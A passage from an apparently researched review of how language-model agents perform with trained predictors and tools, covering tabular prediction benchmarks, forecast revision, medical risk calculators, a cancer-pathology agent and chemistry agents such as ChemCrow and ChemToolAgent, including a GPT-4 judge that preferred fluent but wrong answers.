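GPT-4o-mini's predictions also depended on details that should not matter. With ten examples of the exponential kind, renaming the variables (for example, from "X0" to "First_Variable") changed the average error by 82%. Reversing the order of the examples raised it from 0.87 to 1.48. When Liu and colleagues added a sentence telling the model that the examples were in no particular order, the error was still 1.26. Reordering the rows changed a random forest's error by only 0.15% on average.

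These studies give good reason to expect a trained predictor to beat a language model on numerical data, but they don't settle whether PitchCraft's does. Its predictor uses only six features and was trained on 56 records, so wide tables and a lack of examples would hinder a language model less than they did in some of these tests. Both studies also hid what the columns meant, whereas Gemini, if asked to price an eight-week software project, could use what it learned in training about the cost of such work. Garnelo and Czarnecki also have an interest in the outcome, since they wrote a white paper on Nexus, a predictive model designed for tables.

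### When a model looks for an answer that is not there

PitchCraft's agent has a predictor that people built in advance. Many assistants have only a table of past cases and the ability to run code, so they must first recognise that a question calls for a prediction and then build a predictor themselves. Ji, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether assistants can do this in *TOPBENCH*, using 779 questions about 35 tables on health, finance and everyday decisions. In one question, a 51-year-old man describes himself and asks what medical insurance bill to expect. Nobody in the table matches him exactly, so the answer must be an estimate.

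Ji and colleagues ran the same models first with the table in the prompt and no tools, then with the ability to write and run Python code. The results table gives scores from 0 to 1 for two kinds of question. Numerical estimates earn partial credit for being close and for giving a reasonable range.

| | Single prediction, no tools | Single prediction, with code | Choosing the best option, no tools | Choosing the best option, with code |
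|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.2** | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| **DeepSeek-V3.2-Instruct** | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| **DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking** | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| **Qwen3-Instruct** | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| **Qwen3-Thinking** | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.57 |

Code made little difference to the first four models, even though the comparison favoured it. With code, the models could use the whole table for every prediction question, but without tools they saw only some of the rows for about a quarter of the questions, because those tables were too long for the prompt.

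Code helped Qwen3-Thinking but hurt Qwen3-Instruct. Without tools, Qwen3-Thinking often fell into a loop, such as checking row after row for a person who exactly matched the one in the question, until it ran out of room to answer. Code mostly prevented this. Qwen3-Instruct did worse with code because it tended to filter the table or calculate simple averages when it should have fitted a predictor. DeepSeek's models trained a predictor in over 60% of cases.

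Ji and colleagues tested whether the models had misunderstood the question by telling them which column to predict, the type of task and what the columns meant. Qwen3-Instruct's score on single predictions with code then rose from 0.43 to 0.56, and it used machine-learning libraries much more often. It could evidently write the code but had not identified when it was needed. Its score was still no better than with no tools and no hints (0.57). GPT-5.2 rose from 0.60 to 0.64, and Gemini 3 Flash from 0.66 to 0.69.

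Calling a machine-learning library does not guarantee a valid prediction. Ji and colleagues found that weaker models often passed text columns to methods that accept only numbers. Even code that runs can give a worse prediction than no code. In the insurance example, the true bill was $9,391. DeepSeek-V3.2-Instruct estimated $9,630 to $10,000 without tools, based on similar people in the table, but predicted $13,500 to $14,000 when it used code to fit a linear regression.

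Ji and colleagues attribute the error to linear regression, which adds a fixed amount for each year of age and each point of body mass index and so cannot capture how such factors combine. The same answer gave $8,068 to $11,576 as the range the most similar men had paid, and gave this man's age and weight as the reasons his bill would be "slightly higher". The answer came from a real calculation, but the rougher estimate made without tools was closer to the truth.

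A better predictor would help. Ji and colleagues tested a system that chose among strong statistical methods, giving it the correct target column and details of each case. It scored 0.76 on single predictions, compared with 0.66 for Gemini 3 Flash, the best model with code. This favours PitchCraft's approach of having people build and test the predictor in advance. However, the statistical methods received perfect inputs, so their score doesn't reflect the errors a language model makes when it extracts features from a conversation.

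### When a model revises a statistical forecast

PitchCraft's agent may also change the predictor's price, and no one has tested whether this helps. Researchers have studied similar revisions in forecasting. In *Beyond Naïve Prompting* (2025), a language model receives a statistical forecast and corrects only the parts for which an accompanying text gives relevant information. The prompt in *Beyond Numerical Time Series* (2026) includes an instruction to revise cautiously and limits the size and duration of revisions.

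In *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the travel company Trip.com scored a forecast of daily ticket sales on one Chinese air route before and after such revisions. TimesFM, a general-purpose forecasting model, produced the original forecast from past sales alone. A language model could then look up holidays and earlier sales and change the forecast for particular dates, giving its evidence each time. The system kept both forecasts, which makes the effect of each change easy to measure.

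The table gives mean absolute errors in arbitrary units, because the company rescaled its sales figures. It also includes Prophet, an older statistical method that Liao and colleagues supplied with holiday dates.

| | TimesFM | TimesFM, revised by the language model | Prophet |
|---|---|---|---|
| **23 days, including Spring Festival** | 530 | 119 | 342 |
| Spring Festival only (9 days) | 857 | 102 | 507 |
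| **126 days, including four holidays** | 260 | 186 | 183 |

In the shorter test, the revisions cut the error by more than three quarters. TimesFM had forecast between 842 and 1,449 sales a day during Spring Festival, as if the holiday were an ordinary period. The language model found that sales during the same holiday a year earlier had mostly been between about 350 and 520 a day, and replaced the forecast with those values. This correction used calendar information that TimesFM had not received. In PitchCraft's illustration, by contrast, the agent's reasons for raising the price were already among the predictor's inputs.

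Over 126 days, the revised forecast was no better on average than Prophet's. On the 106 days outside the holidays, the average error, calculated from the published figures, was about 204 before revision and 205 after it, compared with 153 for Prophet. The language model's revisions removed most of the error on holidays but almost none on ordinary days, where a different statistical method would have helped more.

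Liao and colleagues acknowledge that they have not run a large-scale test. Their results cover one route and a few holidays, and come from the company's own system. They also did not compare the language model with a simple rule that copies last year's sales for each holiday. The language model did essentially that for Spring Festival in the shorter test, so the rule might have achieved much of the same gain.

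## Medical risk calculators and image classifiers

Hospitals have long used statistical predictors called risk scores or clinical calculators. Researchers record what happened to a group of patients, fit a model that relates the outcome to facts such as age and test results, and publish the model as a formula or a points table. A doctor, or a language model with the right tool, can then apply it to a new patient.

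Some clinical calculators only convert values, such as one that uses an agreed table to turn a dose of one steroid into the equivalent dose of another. Others make predictions about a patient, and the formula alone may not show which kind a calculator is. The Cockcroft–Gault equation for kidney function multiplies 140 minus the patient's age by their weight, then divides by 72 times the level of creatinine, a waste product, in their blood. In *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes*, Zhong, Luo and colleagues (2026) apply it to an 87-year-old man who weighs 48 kg and has a creatinine level of 1.4 mg/dL, and get 25.24 mL/min. The arithmetic is exact, but the equation's constants come from measurements of other patients, so the result is only an estimate of how well this man's kidneys work.

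### A risk score worked by hand

Many risk scores use logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. Suppose an invented score predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. It gives one point for each decade of age over 50, two points for diabetes and three for heart failure. If $S$ is the total, the probability of a return is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,4 - 0.4S}}.$$

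A 70-year-old with diabetes and heart failure has 2 + 2 + 3 = 7 points. The exponent is 4 − 2.8 = 1.2, and $e^{1.2}$ is about 3.32, so the risk is 1/4.32, or 23%.

If the patient's notes never mention heart failure but list a drug that doctors prescribe for it, the language model that fills in the inputs may fail to infer the condition. If so, the total falls to 4 points, the exponent rises to 2.4, and the calculator returns 8%. This is the same kind of error as a misread feature in PitchCraft. The calculator has worked correctly, and a reader who sees only the 8% has no reason to suspect a mistake.

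The effect of a missed input depends on the patient's other risks. For a 50-year-old without diabetes, missing the heart failure lowers the calculated risk from 5.7% to 1.8%, a drop of about 4 percentage points. The older patient's calculated risk drops by 15 points, even though the omission divides the odds (the chance of returning divided by the chance of not returning) by about 3.3 in both patients. The number of misread inputs is therefore a poor measure of the error in the calculated risk.

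### Why a calculator can beat a general code tool

Goodell and colleagues (2025) compared unaided language models with models given retrieved documents, a code interpreter that runs any program the model writes, or calculators built for the task. In a post about the work, *Why Are Large Language Models Bad at Medical Math?*, the team describes testing 48 calculations, from liver transplant scores to stroke risk. Doctors usually do these on websites such as MDCalc, which are designed for people, so the team built OpenMedCalc, a set of calculators that a language model can call.

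The purpose-built calculators helped more than retrieval alone or code alone. Ahn (2026), in *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?*, reports that the calculators cut wrong answers from 88% to 16% for agents based on LLaMA, Meta's language model, and from 64% to 4.8% for those based on GPT.

A likely reason is that each of the other aids solves only part of the problem. Retrieval can supply a formula, but the model still has to do the arithmetic. A code interpreter does the arithmetic, but with whatever formula the model remembers. A purpose-built calculator already contains the formula, the thresholds and the unit conversions. The model can also use the calculator's list of required inputs as a guide to what to look for in the patient's notes.

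Later tests support this explanation. They use *MedCalc-Bench* (Khandekar, Jin and colleagues, 2024), a set of patient notes and questions built to test medical calculation. Krohn-Grimberghe (2026), in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, ran GLM-4.6V, a mid-range model, on 1,100 of these cases with and without the relevant formula in the prompt. The formula raised accuracy from 51.9% to 81.5%. The model could run Python throughout, although the prompt did not mention it, so the ability to run code did not make up for a missing or misremembered formula.

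Zhong and colleagues used a corrected version of the benchmark, also with 1,100 test cases, and divided the work between two models. GPT-5.5 wrote a program for each of the 55 calculators. Qwen3-8B, a small model that the team trained further on this task, read each patient's notes and extracted the inputs. The program then computed the answer.

| How the answer was produced | Correct answers |
|---|---|
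| Qwen3-8B, one worked example in the prompt, no tools | 62.73% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained further, no tools | 69.46% |
| Trained Qwen3-8B, calculators that GPT-5.5 wrote directly | 73.27% |
| Trained Qwen3-8B, calculators that GPT-5.5 wrote from retrieved rules and repaired | 86.73% |

In the last setup, GPT-5.5 received the published rules for each calculator before writing a program for it. Zhong and colleagues ran each program on eight solved cases and returned any errors for GPT-5.5 to fix, up to four times. When given perfect inputs, the programs GPT-5.5 had written directly were right 74.45% of the time, and those written from the rules and repaired were right 94.91%. Most of the benefit therefore came from more accurate calculator programs.

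Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 86.73% to 79.18% when Zhong and colleagues removed the list of inputs, along with the worked examples, from its prompt.

Some of the gain from repair may be specific to the benchmark. The eight solved cases came from the benchmark's training data, and GPT-5.5 could have learned from them how the benchmark rounds numbers or formats dates. That would raise the score without making the calculators more accurate for a doctor. Zhong and colleagues did not test retrieval and repair separately or try calculators outside the original 55.

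### Misread notes and faulty calculators

Zhong and colleagues traced 80 of their system's 146 wrong answers to misread notes and the other 66 to the calculators. One misreading affected a HEART score, which rates patients with chest pain from 0 to 10. A 47-year-old man had diabetes and high blood pressure and took atorvastatin, which lowers cholesterol. Qwen3-8B did not infer that he had high cholesterol, so the calculator counted two risk factors instead of three and returned 4 instead of 5.

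In one of the calculator errors, Qwen3-8B correctly extracted a dose of hydrocortisone. But the program searched the drug's name for "cortisone" before "hydrocortisone", so it converted the dose as if the drug were cortisone. It returned 4.89 mg of the equivalent steroid instead of 6.03 mg. The program would repeat this mistake for every patient taking hydrocortisone.

Calculators written by people also contain such errors. Krohn-Grimberghe checked the 55 programs that came with the original benchmark and found more than 20 faults. In one score, a misspelled variable name meant that patients with liver disease never got the points for it. The benchmark used these programs to produce its answer key, so a model that applied the correct rule could lose marks.

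The best current models may gain less from purpose-built calculators. Zhong and colleagues cite another team's test in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote its own Python for each case and got 86.24% right, about the same as Zhong and colleagues' system. A stronger model presumably remembers more of the formulas, which would narrow the gap that Goodell and colleagues found between calculators and code. But there is no matching score for Sonnet 4.6 without Python, so we can't tell how much Python helped.

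GLM-4.6V failed 198 cases when its prompt included the formula and extra guidance. Krohn-Grimberghe also gave these cases to GPT-5.2-Thinking, which solved 140 of them with the formula, web search and other tools. Krohn-Grimberghe attributes 19 of the remaining 58 to faults in the benchmark or its scoring and 10 to ambiguity, which leaves 29 likely errors by the model.

### AgentMD: turning published scores into tools

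Building calculators by hand is slow, and medical journals contain far more risk scores than any website offers. *AgentMD* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used language models to build calculators from the abstracts of research papers. A keyword search found 339,952 articles, and GPT-3.5 picked out 33,033 that seemed to describe a new risk score. GPT-4 turned these into 24,190 draft calculators, each with a Python program, a description of eligible patients and an explanation of what the results mean. GPT-4 then checked every draft against six criteria, such as whether the program matched the abstract, and 2,164 passed.

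Because GPT-4 had checked its own work, Jin and colleagues had three annotators review 100 of the finished calculators, the 50 most cited and 50 others chosen at random. The annotators judged the calculation correct in 87.6% of cases and the interpretation correct in 89.0%. An annotator also calculated 500 results by hand, using the abstracts or existing online calculators, and AgentMD's answers matched 91.6% of them. On 100 harder examples, including some with values close to a threshold, 84.0% matched.

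Jin and colleagues then tested the whole process on RiskQA, a set of 350 multiple-choice questions that each describe a patient without naming the calculator to use. AgentMD searched its library, chose a calculator from the ten closest matches, ran it and picked an answer. With GPT-4 as its language model, it got 87.7% right, compared with 40.9% for GPT-4 without the library. With GPT-3.5, the scores were 54.6% and 32.1%.

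The unaided GPT-4 was given the same questions and told to reason step by step, but it had no calculators, search or code. To match the answer key, it often had to produce the exact point values of an obscure score from memory. Jin and colleagues could find no online version of 96% of the 50 calculators they sampled at random. A GPT-4 that could look up the original abstract and run code would have been a more demanding comparison.

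RiskQA also favours AgentMD because Jin and colleagues based its questions on calculators in AgentMD's own library that annotators had already approved, so a correct tool was always available. The score measures how well AgentMD finds and runs a good calculator, but not how often its library would contain one for a patient in a clinic.

AgentMD sometimes answered correctly without using the right calculator. It chose the intended one for 82.3% of the questions but answered 87.7% correctly, so at least 19 of its correct answers must have come from a different calculator or a lucky choice among the options.

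Real notes were harder for AgentMD. Jin and colleagues used it to apply 16 common calculators to 698 emergency department notes, then had physicians review the five patients with the highest risk on each calculator. Among patients who were at least partly eligible for the calculator, the physicians rated 52.3% of the calculations fully correct and 28.5% partly correct. AgentMD did worst on the HEART score and a rule for neck injuries, because it made wrong assumptions about facts missing from the notes. Errors are probably more common among the reviewed patients than in the full set, since a mistake that inflates a patient's risk also makes that patient more likely to be reviewed.

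### Choosing the calculator

A model can extract every input correctly and still use the wrong calculator. In *Humans and Large Language Models in Clinical Decision Support*, Wan, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested whether nine language models could choose the right one. They took published case reports in which doctors had used a calculator, cut each report off before the calculator's name appeared, and asked the models which of several calculators to use. The correct answer to one question in five was "None of the above."

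The best model, OpenAI's o1, got 66.0% right on 100 questions that two medical trainees also answered. The trainees averaged 79.5%, but one scored 90.0% and the other 69.0%, so most of their lead came from one person. Neither the models nor the trainees could look anything up. On all 1,009 questions, o1 scored 75.4%.

Some of the choices marked wrong were reasonable, because the answer key lists the calculator that the original doctors used, and another may suit the same patient. Wan and colleagues counted such cases separately when they reviewed the models' errors. They found that the strongest models misunderstood the case more often than they misunderstood the calculator. For instance, GPT-4o sometimes assumed that a patient who already had an organ failure score did not need another, although doctors may repeat the score as a patient's condition changes.

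*MedMCP-Calc* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on requests closer to those a doctor might make. It gave 23 models 118 tasks that described a clinical goal without naming the calculators needed. The models could query a database of patient records, search the web and run Python. Even the strongest, including Claude Opus 4.5, had trouble choosing all the calculators a task required. Models also tended to do calculations themselves when they could have used Python.

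Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2026) show in *MedCalc-Pro* that a system's score can depend heavily on whether the question names the calculator. MedRaC, which retrieves formulas and runs them as code, was the best of three existing systems when the question named the calculator. On 62 cases in which the question gave only a goal and one score fed into another, it retrieved no valid tool and scored zero. Systems that do well on MedCalc-Bench, where the question names the calculator, may therefore do much worse when they have to choose one themselves.

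### Image classifiers in a cancer agent

Some medical predictors take an image instead of a list of facts. Ferber, El Nahhas and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of an autonomous artificial intelligence agent for clinical decision-making*, gave GPT-4 three classifiers for images of tumour tissue. Two predict whether the tumour has a mutation in the genes *KRAS* or *BRAF*. The third predicts whether it has microsatellite instability, a defect in DNA repair that can affect the choice of treatment. Each returns a yes-or-no prediction and a probability.

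The agent could also call MedSAM, which outlines a tumour on a scan so that its area can be measured. It had access to a model that describes scans, a calculator, web search and OncoKB, a database of cancer mutations and drugs. After using these tools, it searched a collection of about 6,800 medical documents and wrote an answer with citations.

Ferber and colleagues wrote 20 fictional patient cases and listed 109 items that a good set of answers should contain, such as a particular drug combination. The agent's answers included 95 of them (87.2%), while answers from GPT-4 without tools or documents included 30.3%. This score measures completeness, although the paper's abstract calls it "decision-making accuracy". GPT-4 left out about 70% of the expected items, which does not mean that 70% of what it wrote was false.

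Four oncologists also checked the factual accuracy of the agent's answers. They judged 223 of its 245 statements correct (91.0%), 16 incorrect and 6 potentially harmful. Of its 257 citations, 194 supported the statement they accompanied. The study has no matching correctness score for GPT-4 without tools, so it can't show whether the tools made individual statements more factual.

It is also unclear which tools drove the gain in completeness. Ferber and colleagues did not remove tools one at a time, and their comparison removed all the tools and the medical documents together. Their published cases suggest that the scans mattered a lot. In one, the agent used MedSAM to outline a tumour in scans from two dates and the calculator to find that it had grown by a factor of 2.14. Without the images, GPT-4 sometimes gave a generic answer and sometimes wrongly assumed that the cancer had progressed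 or disappeared. Much of the agent's advantage may therefore come from evidence that the unaided model never received.

Models given the same tools did not use them equally well. GPT-4 successfully made 56 of the 64 tool calls that the cases required (87.5%). Llama-3 70B completed only 39.1% of the required calls, and it sometimes invented tumour locations for the imaging tool to analyse.

A classifier's estimate can also be mistaken for a fact. In one case, a classifier predicted a *BRAF* mutation that doctors already suspected, and the agent then looked up treatments for it in OncoKB. Ferber and colleagues describe the classifier as "confirming" the mutation, but it had only estimated a probability from the appearance of the tissue. If the patient doesn't have the mutation, the OncoKB entry doesn't apply, even if it is accurate. In two other cases, the patient's records conflicted with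 the classifier's prediction, and the agent handled this better by pointing out the conflict and recommending a genetic test.

*Agentic systems in computational pathology*, a review of the field, concludes that these 20 cases show technical feasibility but not clinical effectiveness. *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* (2026), which covers broader tests, reports only modest gains from agent systems, which took more than twice as long to answer and still hallucinated despite built-in checks.

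### When a correct score is wrong for the patient

RiskQA and MedCalc-Bench both test whether a system gets the same result as a reference calculator. They don't test whether that result is right for the patient, which depends on whether the score suits that kind of patient.

The invented readmission score gave a 70-year-old with diabetes and heart failure a 23% risk. Suppose its developers fitted it to data from a hospital that sends patients home early. A second hospital keeps them longer and arranges home visits, so the odds of readmission are half as high for every type of patient, and the true risk for this patient is about 13%. A language model at the second hospital could choose this score, extract every input, calculate perfectly and still answer 23%. A benchmark based on the formula would mark that answer correct even though it is far too high.

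AgentMD handles part of this problem by storing a description of eligible patients with each calculator. Jin and colleagues explain that a score's interpretation is based on the people in the original study, so the agent should apply it only to patients who meet that study's criteria. In the emergency department test, the physicians judged 80.6% of the patients eligible for the calculator and 10.6% ineligible. However, checking eligibility would not have helped at the second hospital, where the patient could meet every criterion. AgentMD's descriptions also come from abstracts, which may omit details in the full paper.

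Scores can also become outdated. Krohn-Grimberghe notes that some formulas have several versions, such as the 2009 and 2021 CKD-EPI equations for kidney function. A model can calculate both versions correctly and get different results for the same patient.

Jin and colleagues also ran a more direct test, comparing predictions with actual deaths in hospital, using admission notes from a public database. They had enough outcome data to test 604 calculators. For each one, they compared how well AgentMD and unaided GPT-4 ranked the eligible patients by risk. AgentMD did better for 113 calculators, or 19%. This result is much weaker than the one on RiskQA, where the answer key came from the calculators themselves.

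The 19% probably understates the value of a well-chosen score. Many of the calculators predict something other than death in hospital, such as four-year survival, and a language model's ratings of urgency and severity also affected AgentMD's rankings. But most calculators had fewer than 100 eligible patients, so some of the 113 may have performed better by chance.

Ferber and colleagues trained and tested their classifiers on images from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection, and took the images for the 20 cases from the same collection. The classifiers have therefore not been tested on a new population. The researchers acknowledge that the tools need independent validation and suggest replacing them with better-tested ones before clinical use.

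A classifier's positive results are also less reliable when the condition is rarer, even if it reads images just as well. Suppose a classifier detects 90% of tumours with a certain mutation and correctly clears 90% of those without it. If 300 of 1,000 patients have the mutation, it flags 270 of them and 70 others by mistake, so 79% of its positive results are correct. If only 100 have it, the classifier flags 90 of them and 90 others, so 50% are correct. An agent that looked up a drug for each positive result would then choose drugs for a mutation that half of those patients do not have.

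## Chemistry agents, and the judge that preferred wrong answers

Most tests of medical calculators compare each answer with a key. Many chemistry problems have no single right answer, because there may be several ways to make the same molecule, so an evaluator has to judge each response on its merits. In an early test of this kind, expert chemists preferred the answers a model gave with tools, but a language model acting as judge preferred the answers the same model gave without them.

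The tool-augmented model was ChemCrow, which Bran, Cox and colleagues introduced in a 2023 preprint, *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools*, published in a journal in 2024. They gave GPT-4 access to 18 tools. Some searched the web or looked up a compound's price, and others calculated simple properties such as molecular weight. Two used trained predictors from IBM, one to predict a reaction's product and the other to plan a synthesis, the series of reactions that makes a target molecule from available ingredients.

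ChemCrow planned syntheses of an insect repellent and three catalysts, and IBM's robotic laboratory carried them out successfully. Bran and colleagues acknowledge that a person with access to the same tools would probably have got the same result.

When asked for a molecule that absorbs light most strongly at 369 nanometres, ChemCrow also trained its own predictor, a random forest, on known molecules and used it to pick a candidate. Chemists made the molecule and measured its peak absorption at 336 nanometres, 33 below the target.

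### What the chemists preferred

Bran and colleagues compared ChemCrow with unaided GPT-4 on 14 tasks in synthesis, molecular design and chemical reasoning, which they developed with expert chemists. Four chemists scored each answer for correct chemistry, quality of reasoning and task completion, and said which answer they preferred. The team shuffled the order of the answers and added a step that rewrote ChemCrow's output as an ordinary reply, to hide which system had written which answer.

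The chemists strongly preferred ChemCrow overall. *A review of large language models and autonomous agents in chemistry*, which one of ChemCrow's developers co-wrote, gives accuracy scores of 9.24 out of 10 for ChemCrow and 4.79 for GPT-4.

GPT-4 did better only on easy tasks, such as making paracetamol or the insect repellent DEET, where it could write a fuller answer from memory. ChemCrow may have been at a disadvantage on these tasks because it was instructed to favour tools over what it already knew. ChemCrow did better on harder tasks and less familiar molecules.

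In the preprint, the chemists rated ChemCrow higher on all three criteria, including the quality of its reasoning, but the journal version describes the two systems' reasoning as similar. Similar scores would make sense, since GPT-4 did the reasoning in both systems.

ChemCrow also misread some correct tool results. In the preprint, Bran and colleagues ran one task five times, and the tools returned the right products every time. In two of the five runs, ChemCrow described a single bond between two carbon atoms in one product as a double bond, so it explained the reaction incorrectly.

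### Why the judge disagreed

Bran and colleagues also told a separate instance of GPT-4, which they called EvaluatorGPT, to grade the answers as a teacher would. On average, it scored unaided GPT-4 higher than ChemCrow.

One task was to plan a synthesis of Takemoto's catalyst. ChemCrow proposed joining two compounds in a single step, and a synthesis of this kind worked in IBM's robotic laboratory. GPT-4 proposed six steps. The first protects an alcohol group, although the catalyst has none. The third makes 3,5-bis(trifluoromethyl)phenylamine from 3,5-bis(trifluoromethyl)aniline, but these are two names for the same compound. EvaluatorGPT nevertheless gave GPT-4 the higher grade, writing that its answer "demonstrates a deep understanding of organic synthesis".

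Bran and colleagues conclude that the judge relied on fluency and apparent completeness because it lacked the chemistry knowledge to find the errors. This is plausible, since a model that writes a flawed six-step route will probably fail to detect the flaws when it grades the route. But the judge and the chemists worked under different conditions, which could explain some of the disagreement.

The judge's instructions were to grade only whether an answer addressed the task and whether its overall thought process was correct. They did not reward style, but unlike the chemists' form, they included no separate score for the correctness of the chemistry. A long answer can address every part of a task and still be wrong. However, the rubric does not fully explain the judge's preference for wrong answers, because the thought process behind the six-step route was also wrong.

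The chemists could also spot errors much more easily because Bran and colleagues converted the molecules in each answer into drawings, which make it clearer when a step leads to the wrong product. They often had to interpret GPT-4's answers to draw the molecules, because the names it gave did not match the reactions it described. The judge received the written answers, and the paper mentions no tools for checking them. HalluHard's judge, by contrast, could look up and read the sources that an answer cited.

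The judge is less likely to have favoured its own writing, because GPT-4 had written both sets of answers. One could separate the other explanations by giving the judge the chemists' criteria, then the drawings, then pairs of answers rewritten in the same style, and seeing which change altered its preference. Bran and colleagues did not do this, and the judge graded only 14 tasks. Their results show that this judge was unreliable on these tasks, but not how much of the problem came from fluent writing.

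### Specialised tasks

In *ChemToolAgent*, Yu, Baker and colleagues (2024) compared models with and without tools on far more problems and scored the responses against known answers. They expanded ChemCrow's toolkit to 29 tools and used GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both now several generations old, as the language model.

The specialised problems came from SMolInstruct, a collection of 14 tasks, with 50 questions from each. Most use SMILES, a notation that represents a molecule as a line of text (the solvent acetonitrile is `CC#N`). The table gives the percentage of correct answers on four of the tasks. The last row shows how specialised predictors did without a language model.

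| | Name a molecule from its SMILES | Predict side effects | Predict a reaction's product | Find the ingredients for a product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o, unaided** | 0 | 44 | 12 | 0 |
| **GPT-4o with ChemToolAgent's tools** | 70 | 70 | 78 | 42 |
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet, unaided** | 2 | 62 | 22 | 0 |
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet with ChemToolAgent's tools** | 70 | 68 | 80 | 42 |
| **Specialised predictors alone** | 54 | 70 | 78 | 42 |

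Tools raised most of these scores greatly. The exception is Claude's score on side effects, which rose from 62% to 68%. That is only three more correct answers out of 50 and could easily be due to chance. GPT-4o's unaided 44% on the same task is no better than guessing, because the questions are yes-or-no.

On three of the four tasks, GPT-4o with tools scored exactly the same as the specialised predictor alone. The language model mainly chose the right tool and passed on its output. On the fourth task, naming molecules, GPT-4o with tools did better than the predictor, probably because the naming tool can also search databases such as PubChem. That tool can therefore return either a stored record or a neural network's guess.

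Six of the 29 tools are trained predictors. They estimate a compound's solubility, how it divides between an oily liquid and water, and the probability that it is toxic, causes particular side effects, blocks HIV or passes from the blood into the brain. All six use Uni-Mol, a neural network for molecular structures, and Yu and colleagues kept the test questions out of the tools' training data. IBM provides the two reaction tools, which are also trained predictors.

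### When the tool is wrong

Yu and colleagues worked with a chemistry expert to examine 102 errors that ChemToolAgent, running on GPT-4o, made on the specialised tasks. More than 99% came from the tools, mainly because the predictors are sometimes wrong. The language model usually chose the right tool and called it correctly, so a better model would have corrected few of these errors unless it could also tell when to doubt a prediction.

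Doubting a prediction can also make an answer worse. For one compound, the toxicity predictor returned a 7.85% probability of toxicity, with a note that the result came from a neural network and might be wrong. ChemToolAgent then consulted PubChem, got a conflicting result and answered that the compound was toxic. The answer key listed it as non-toxic. PubChem's records may use a broader definition of toxicity than the key, but the agent did not account for this.

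Across all 50 toxicity questions, a specialised predictor alone got 90% right, compared with 82% for ChemToolAgent with GPT-4o and 58% with Claude. If the agent's own predictor was about as accurate as the standalone one, the language models must have changed or misused many correct predictions.

In another case, the agent wrongly trusted a tool. The question asked which of fluorine, silicon, oxygen and calcium has the lowest electron affinity, a measure of how strongly an atom attracts an extra electron. The agent recalled the general trend across the periodic table, then searched the web. The search tool, which uses a language model to summarise what it finds, returned silicon, and the agent repeated this answer. That answer was grounded in the tool result, but the correct answer is calcium.

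### General questions

The second half of the study used exam questions, which require general knowledge and several steps of reasoning. They came from the chemistry sections of MMLU (school and college questions), SciBench (college calculations) and GPQA (graduate questions). The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over three runs.

| | MMLU (70 questions) | SciBench (223 questions) | GPQA (93 questions) |
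|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o, unaided** | 80.5 | 60.7 | 40.5 |
| **GPT-4o with ChemToolAgent's tools** | 71.0 | 60.1 | 33.8 |
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet, unaided** | 76.7 | 60.7 | 52.3 |
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet with ChemToolAgent's tools** | 70.0 | 65.9 | 45.9 |

Tools lowered the score in five of the six comparisons, although GPT-4o's drop on SciBench was negligible. The exception was Claude on SciBench, where it often used Python for the calculations. The drops on MMLU look larger than they would on a typical exam, because Yu and colleagues removed the questions that every model answered correctly in a preliminary test.

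Over 90% of the 64 MMLU errors the researchers examined were reasoning errors. In one question, a gram of rubidium reacts with a gram of bromine. The agent used Python to find that there were 0.0117 moles of rubidium and 0.0063 moles of bromine, and correctly worked out that the rubidium needed only 0.00585 moles of bromine. It still concluded that the bromine would run out first, even though there was more than enough.

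The reaction predictor could answer questions in the specialised tasks outright, but no tool could do that for these questions. The model had to combine the results itself, so the tools helped it less. That doesn't explain why it did worse with tools than without them. Yu and colleagues suggest that choosing tools and reading their output distracts the model from the problem, and that inaccurate results may confuse it.

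Another of their experiments suggests that the loss is avoidable. When the prompt included five worked examples, ChemToolAgent's MMLU score with Claude rose from 70.0% to 82.9%, above unaided Claude's 78.6% with five examples. With GPT-4o, it rose from 71.0% to 75.7% but stayed below the unaided model's 79.0%. At least for Claude, part of the problem was that the model had not been shown how to use the tools on such questions.

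### Newer chemistry agents

Recent models still gain a lot from tools on specialised work. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Crucible*, tested 14 models on 1,078 tasks, first with 75 tools for jobs such as designing molecules, planning syntheses and simulating reactions, and then with all tools disabled. Every model scored at least twice as high with tools. The best, GLM-5.3, scored 0.545 out of 1 with tools and 0.239 without them.

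Some tasks are impossible without tools. In the 50 optimisation tasks, for example, a model earns points only for reaction conditions it has tested. But these tasks and the 20 that require simulation files together account for at most about 0.03 of GLM-5.3's gain of 0.31.

The models also had trouble using their tools' results. When Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had to identify a molecule from measurements, a tool reported that the model's top candidate had the wrong chemical formula, but the model still ranked it first. On seven design tasks that had no solution, the 14 models proposed a molecule in 90 of 98 attempts, sometimes after concluding that a requirement could not be met.

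Predicting how much product a reaction yields remained especially difficult. Even the best model's predictions were no more accurate than using the same estimate for every reaction. GLM-5.3 predicted a yield of 80% for one reaction whose measured yield was 0.5%. Its reasoning included the possibility that an additive might disable the catalyst, but dismissed it as "speculative".

Crucible does not include the closed flagship models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. *Masked Diffusion Language Agents for Tool-Integrated Chemical Reasoning* (2026) covers some of them and reports that GPT-5.5 often makes too few tool calls to solve a task. That comparison comes from the developers of a competing agent. It also concerns models with tools, so it doesn't show how much the tools helped.

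Neither study repeats Yu and colleagues' test on exam questions. Unaided models have since become strong at answering chemistry questions. In *A framework for evaluating the chemical knowledge and reasoning abilities*, Mirza, Alampara and colleagues (2025) found that the best language models outscored the best chemists in their study on average, although the models failed some basic tasks and were overconfident. Stronger models leave fewer errors for tools to correct, but current models are also better trained to use tools, so the results from 2024 may no longer hold.

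### Do newer judges still prefer fluent errors?

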